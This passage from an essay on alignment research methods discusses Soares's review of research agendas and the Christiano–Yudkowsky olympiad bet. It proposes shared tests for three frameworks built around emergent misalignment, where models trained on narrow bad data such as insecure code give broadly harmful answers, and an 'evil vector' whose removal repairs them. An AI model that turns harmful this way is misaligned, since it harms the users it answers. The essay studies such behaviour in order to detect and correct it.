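Soares did not review shard theory, but he replied to a similar idea, that each step of training makes a system both a little more capable and a little better behaved. He expects many gains in ability to come from somewhere other than training, just as much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. Shard theorists would have to answer this objection too, since they think values form through reinforcement.

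The review has some weaknesses as a measure. Soares wrote imaginary dialogues with most of the researchers, usually without checking the dialogues with them, and warned that he was probably getting their views wrong in important ways. He also said that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would help if it succeeded. People naturally fund what they believe in, but this means that his ratings and MIRI's grants don't reflect independent opinions.

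His readers disagreed with him about the measure. One of the people behind a plan to train truthful AI replied that the plan was never meant to solve the hard part. This person couldn't yet see the hard part clearly and thought that working on it too early would probably produce work that missed the point. Another reader complained that nobody discussed an agent he had designed, which he said he could prove would not try to kill everyone if a certain setting was high enough. A third thought that understanding natural abstractions would not be enough, because researchers would also have to know what form a mind stores them in. This was close to the objection about scrambled information that Wentworth accepted the following year. Others doubted that a sharp left turn was likely.

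The review gives people who share Soares's expectations a common problem but no results, because nobody can try a plan and see whether it survives the sharp left turn. Soares expects researchers to get little more evidence in advance than they already have, and on that view only arguments can change the ratings.

Soares also gives a reason for wanting variety that doesn't depend on a shared payoff. If a hundred largely unrelated research agendas each looked as promising to him as natural abstractions, he would start to like the odds. If each had an independent 1% chance of solving the problem, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If they all relied on the same idea and so succeeded or failed together, it would be only 1%.

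This is a good argument for pursuing many frameworks at once, and it holds even if the groups working on them never communicate. But this variety isn't exploration, because no group's results guide another group's choices. Someone also has to be able to recognise a framework that succeeds. If three frameworks each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 3%.

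### A bet with an agreed score

Two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, did better at finding a result that both would accept. They had argued for years about how AI would develop, and in late 2021 they looked for a question to which they gave different odds. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where school pupils have nine hours over two days to solve six very hard problems.

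In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would perform at gold-medal level under competition conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and set a rule for deciding which problem that was.

Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold medal would double the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, which is one bit of evidence. If no AI had won gold by 2025, the odds would have moved towards Christiano by the ratio of their probabilities for that outcome, 0.92/0.84, or about 1.10. That is roughly an eighth of a bit. Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his forecasts. For example, it might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040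 from 25% to 40%.

In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. The olympiad's coordinators marked the answers. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, based on marks from three former medallists it had chosen. The threshold for gold was 35 points. According to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes and he confirmed the result.

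Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) calls the outcome not entirely clear-cut. But Christiano gets no credit against Yudkowsky for that problem, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. The "no claim" cells in the table of findings mark cases like this.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on a question, a score and a deadline for their bet, but they learned very little from the result. Christiano first wrote that people who had trusted the two of them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. After a reader objected that this was far too strong, Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds much less, since neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought hard about the question.

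The score was also noisy. Christiano had pointed out that an AI could win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit machines, and that it had four years to get lucky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that luck also made the 2025 contest a poor test of whether AI systems had improved, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

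Most importantly, the question was only distantly related to what they disagreed about. Christiano described it as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Yudkowsky had suggested other events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky win before the end of the world was in sight.

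Christiano was right to want a larger set of bets. A single bet like this one provides only one bit of evidence, while ten independent ones, all won by the same side, would provide ten bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. There is no bet like this between any two of the three frameworks.

### What would have to change

Supporters of the frameworks would first need a task that all of them could attempt. It should be small enough to finish and open to theorists as well as experimenters. It should also be possible to score, which rules out "solve alignment".

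Emergent misalignment offers a task on which the frameworks could be compared. Zhang and colleagues trained models on several narrow datasets and scored their replies to 24 questions from the original emergent misalignment study, 320 questions about harmful topics and 1,414 everyday questions. The models were much more harmful on some questions than on others. Suppose a company has a safe original model and a newly trained one that is more useful but sometimes harmful. For each question, a method has to decide which model should answer.

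A shard theorist could try to predict the situations that bring out the bad tendency. A natural abstractions researcher could look inside the network for a concept of harm. An infra-Bayesian could treat the new model's harmfulness as an unknown quantity within some range and write an algorithm that learns from each result.

The groups would also have to agree on how much to penalize a harmful answer. In this invented example, a harmless answer from the new model earns 1 point and any answer from the original model earns 0.

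| Method | Questions sent to the new model | Harmful answers | Score if each harmful answer costs 10 | Score if each costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 600 | 12 | 468 | −612 |
| Cautious | 300 | 1 | 289 | 199 |

The bold method scores higher if the penalty for a harmful answer is less than about 26 points, and the cautious one scores higher if it is more. If the groups chose the penalty after seeing the results, each could choose one that put its own method ahead. If they can't agree on a penalty beforehand, they can publish the two counts and let readers apply their own.

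The frameworks would also need to yield predictions that outsiders can check. Before anyone runs an experiment, each group should state the probability it gives a result and the probability it would give if its framework were wrong. Groups should be allowed to answer "We have no view," because that is honest and lets readers know that the result won't affect the framework. An outsider should judge the outcome, which didn't happen when Turner's team had to decide whether the mouse had two sub-policies.

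The frameworks' vocabularies also need translating, and the best way to translate a term is to pair it with a measurement. For example, "the corner shard is active" could mean that switching off a named part of the network changes the mouse's route in some specified mazes but not in others. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems help translate concepts between two models that make the same predictions, but they can't turn a claim about motivation into one about information.

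Translating a claim sometimes shows that two explanations aren't rivals. Some researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the model taking on a toxic persona, and others to further training undoing some of its safety training. Zhang and colleagues point out that a shift towards a toxic persona could also mean that the model now gives higher probability to bad words it learned before its safety training. In that case the two groups would partly be describing the same thing. Researchers would need to settle how far the explanations overlap before betting on one against the other.

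Researchers should also share the attempts they abandon, as agents do under Michelini and Osorio's total sharing. In a talk on emergent misalignment, Soligo (2025) describes a failed attempt to make a model give bad advice only about medicine, by mixing bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The failure matters to shard theorists, who might have expected the good advice to confine the bad habit to medicine. Wentworth has told critics about his small experiments, and a short account of each, including the uninformative ones, would help people who don't share his intuitions.

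Finally, funders and researchers would need a rule for moving effort when results come in. Without one, a framework could do worst in every test and keep the same staff. The rule should probably apply to newcomers, because an experienced researcher who switches has to give up years of training, while a student has to choose a framework anyway. For example, a funder with ten new places a year could reserve two for each framework and give the other four to whichever has done best in the registered tests.

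The rule should also require enough evidence. If a typical test provides one bit of evidence, the funder could hold the four places in reserve until one framework is three bits ahead, or odds of 8 to 1. The reserved places should have an end date, perhaps after five years, because transient diversity is supposed to end.

### A first test for each framework

Shard theorists could start by forecasting where a badly trained model will misbehave. Before the narrow training, they would rank Zhang and colleagues' everyday questions by how closely each situation resembles the training examples. A good baseline to beat is a simple statistical model that explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores between questions, using only the network's activations for each question before that training.

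Beating it would show that the theory is useful, but would be weaker evidence that the theory is true, since almost anyone would expect more trouble on similar questions. Shard theorists think an agent's history of reinforcement shapes its values, so a more distinctive test would be to train two copies of a model on the same examples in different orders and predict how the copies will differ. Zhang and colleagues changed how fast a model learned at different stages. They found no run that had learned the bad data equally well and behaved much better in general, which is mild evidence that history may matter less than shard theorists expect.

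For natural abstractions, the starting point is the "evil vector", a direction in a network's activations that researchers can remove to make a misaligned model behave well again. Soligo reports that models trained on insecure code, bad medical advice and dangerous sports advice had nearly the same direction, with a similarity above 0.8. In a space that large, unrelated directions would score close to 0. The same vector also repaired models trained on different datasets. But directions can be compared this way only if the models started out as the same network, so the result can't show that separate minds share the concept.

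A better test would use two networks that different teams had trained from scratch. Researchers would find the direction in one network, use neutral texts to learn a translation between the two networks' activations, and then remove the translated direction from a misaligned version of the other network. Wentworth's supporters could register a pass mark, such as correcting at least half as much of the misbehaviour as removing the second network's own direction does. If the test succeeded, a critic could still attribute the result to both networks having been trained on the same internet text. Repeating the test with a network trained only on texts from before 1900, whose writers had different ideas about what was wicked, would help to answer that objection.

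Infra-Bayesians could enter an agent in the task of choosing which model answers. The organisers could sort the questions into five topics, to keep the task simple enough for an agent like Aryal's, and change the new model's harmfulness halfway through without warning. The agent should compete against a standard algorithm for unpredictable rewards and a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior. The Bayesian agent would be a fairer opponent than the ones in Aryal's changing world.

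Its designers could promise fewer harmful answers in the worst tenth of runs, while still sending the new model at least 80% as many questions as the Bayesian agent does. A failure would not disprove Kosoy's theorems, but it would be evidence against their helping in practice. If the designers thought the test was too easy or too unlike the real problem, they could propose a fair one before it started.

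### The case against a common measure now

People who don't yet understand a problem may choose the wrong score for it. The researcher who told Soares that a direct attack would be premature preferred to work on several related things and check now and then whether the central problem had become clearer. This researcher compared the approach to the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck's rising sea, in which a problem gradually becomes easier as the knowledge around it grows. On this view, a shared score would only stop people from building up the knowledge they need to choose a good one.

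A score based on today's networks would also favour some frameworks over others. Infra-Bayesianism would probably score lowest on most networks, since its methods don't yet work with neural networks. Its results may matter in ten years, if they matter at all. Moving people towards whatever scores well now would produce a monoculture, which would be hard to reverse in such a small field. So few people work on natural abstractions that if three left after a poor score, there might be nobody to continue the work when a better test became available.

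Soares's objection is even more serious. If good behaviour in weak systems is little evidence of good behaviour in strong ones, every test described here could mislead all the groups at once. Not everyone accepts that strong systems will differ so much, but a common score on weak systems can't settle that disagreement.

The frameworks may not need ranking. If they are parts of one solution, a funder should ask whether each part is good enough and which is most neglected, and a single ranking would show neither. In that case, the tickets argument and a rough check that each group is still making progress might be all the coordination the field needs.

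These are strong reasons not to judge the frameworks by a single score now, and certainly not to move most of the field's money by one, but they are weaker reasons against a few voluntary tests. Training a model on narrow data is cheap, the first three tests would probably take months, and a group can take part without giving up its own standard. A funder could use the results to fill only the four unreserved places. The tests would mainly take up the time of a few people, which matters for groups this small. But the researchers are already asking students to choose between the frameworks, and for now students have to go by whichever argument they find most persuasive.
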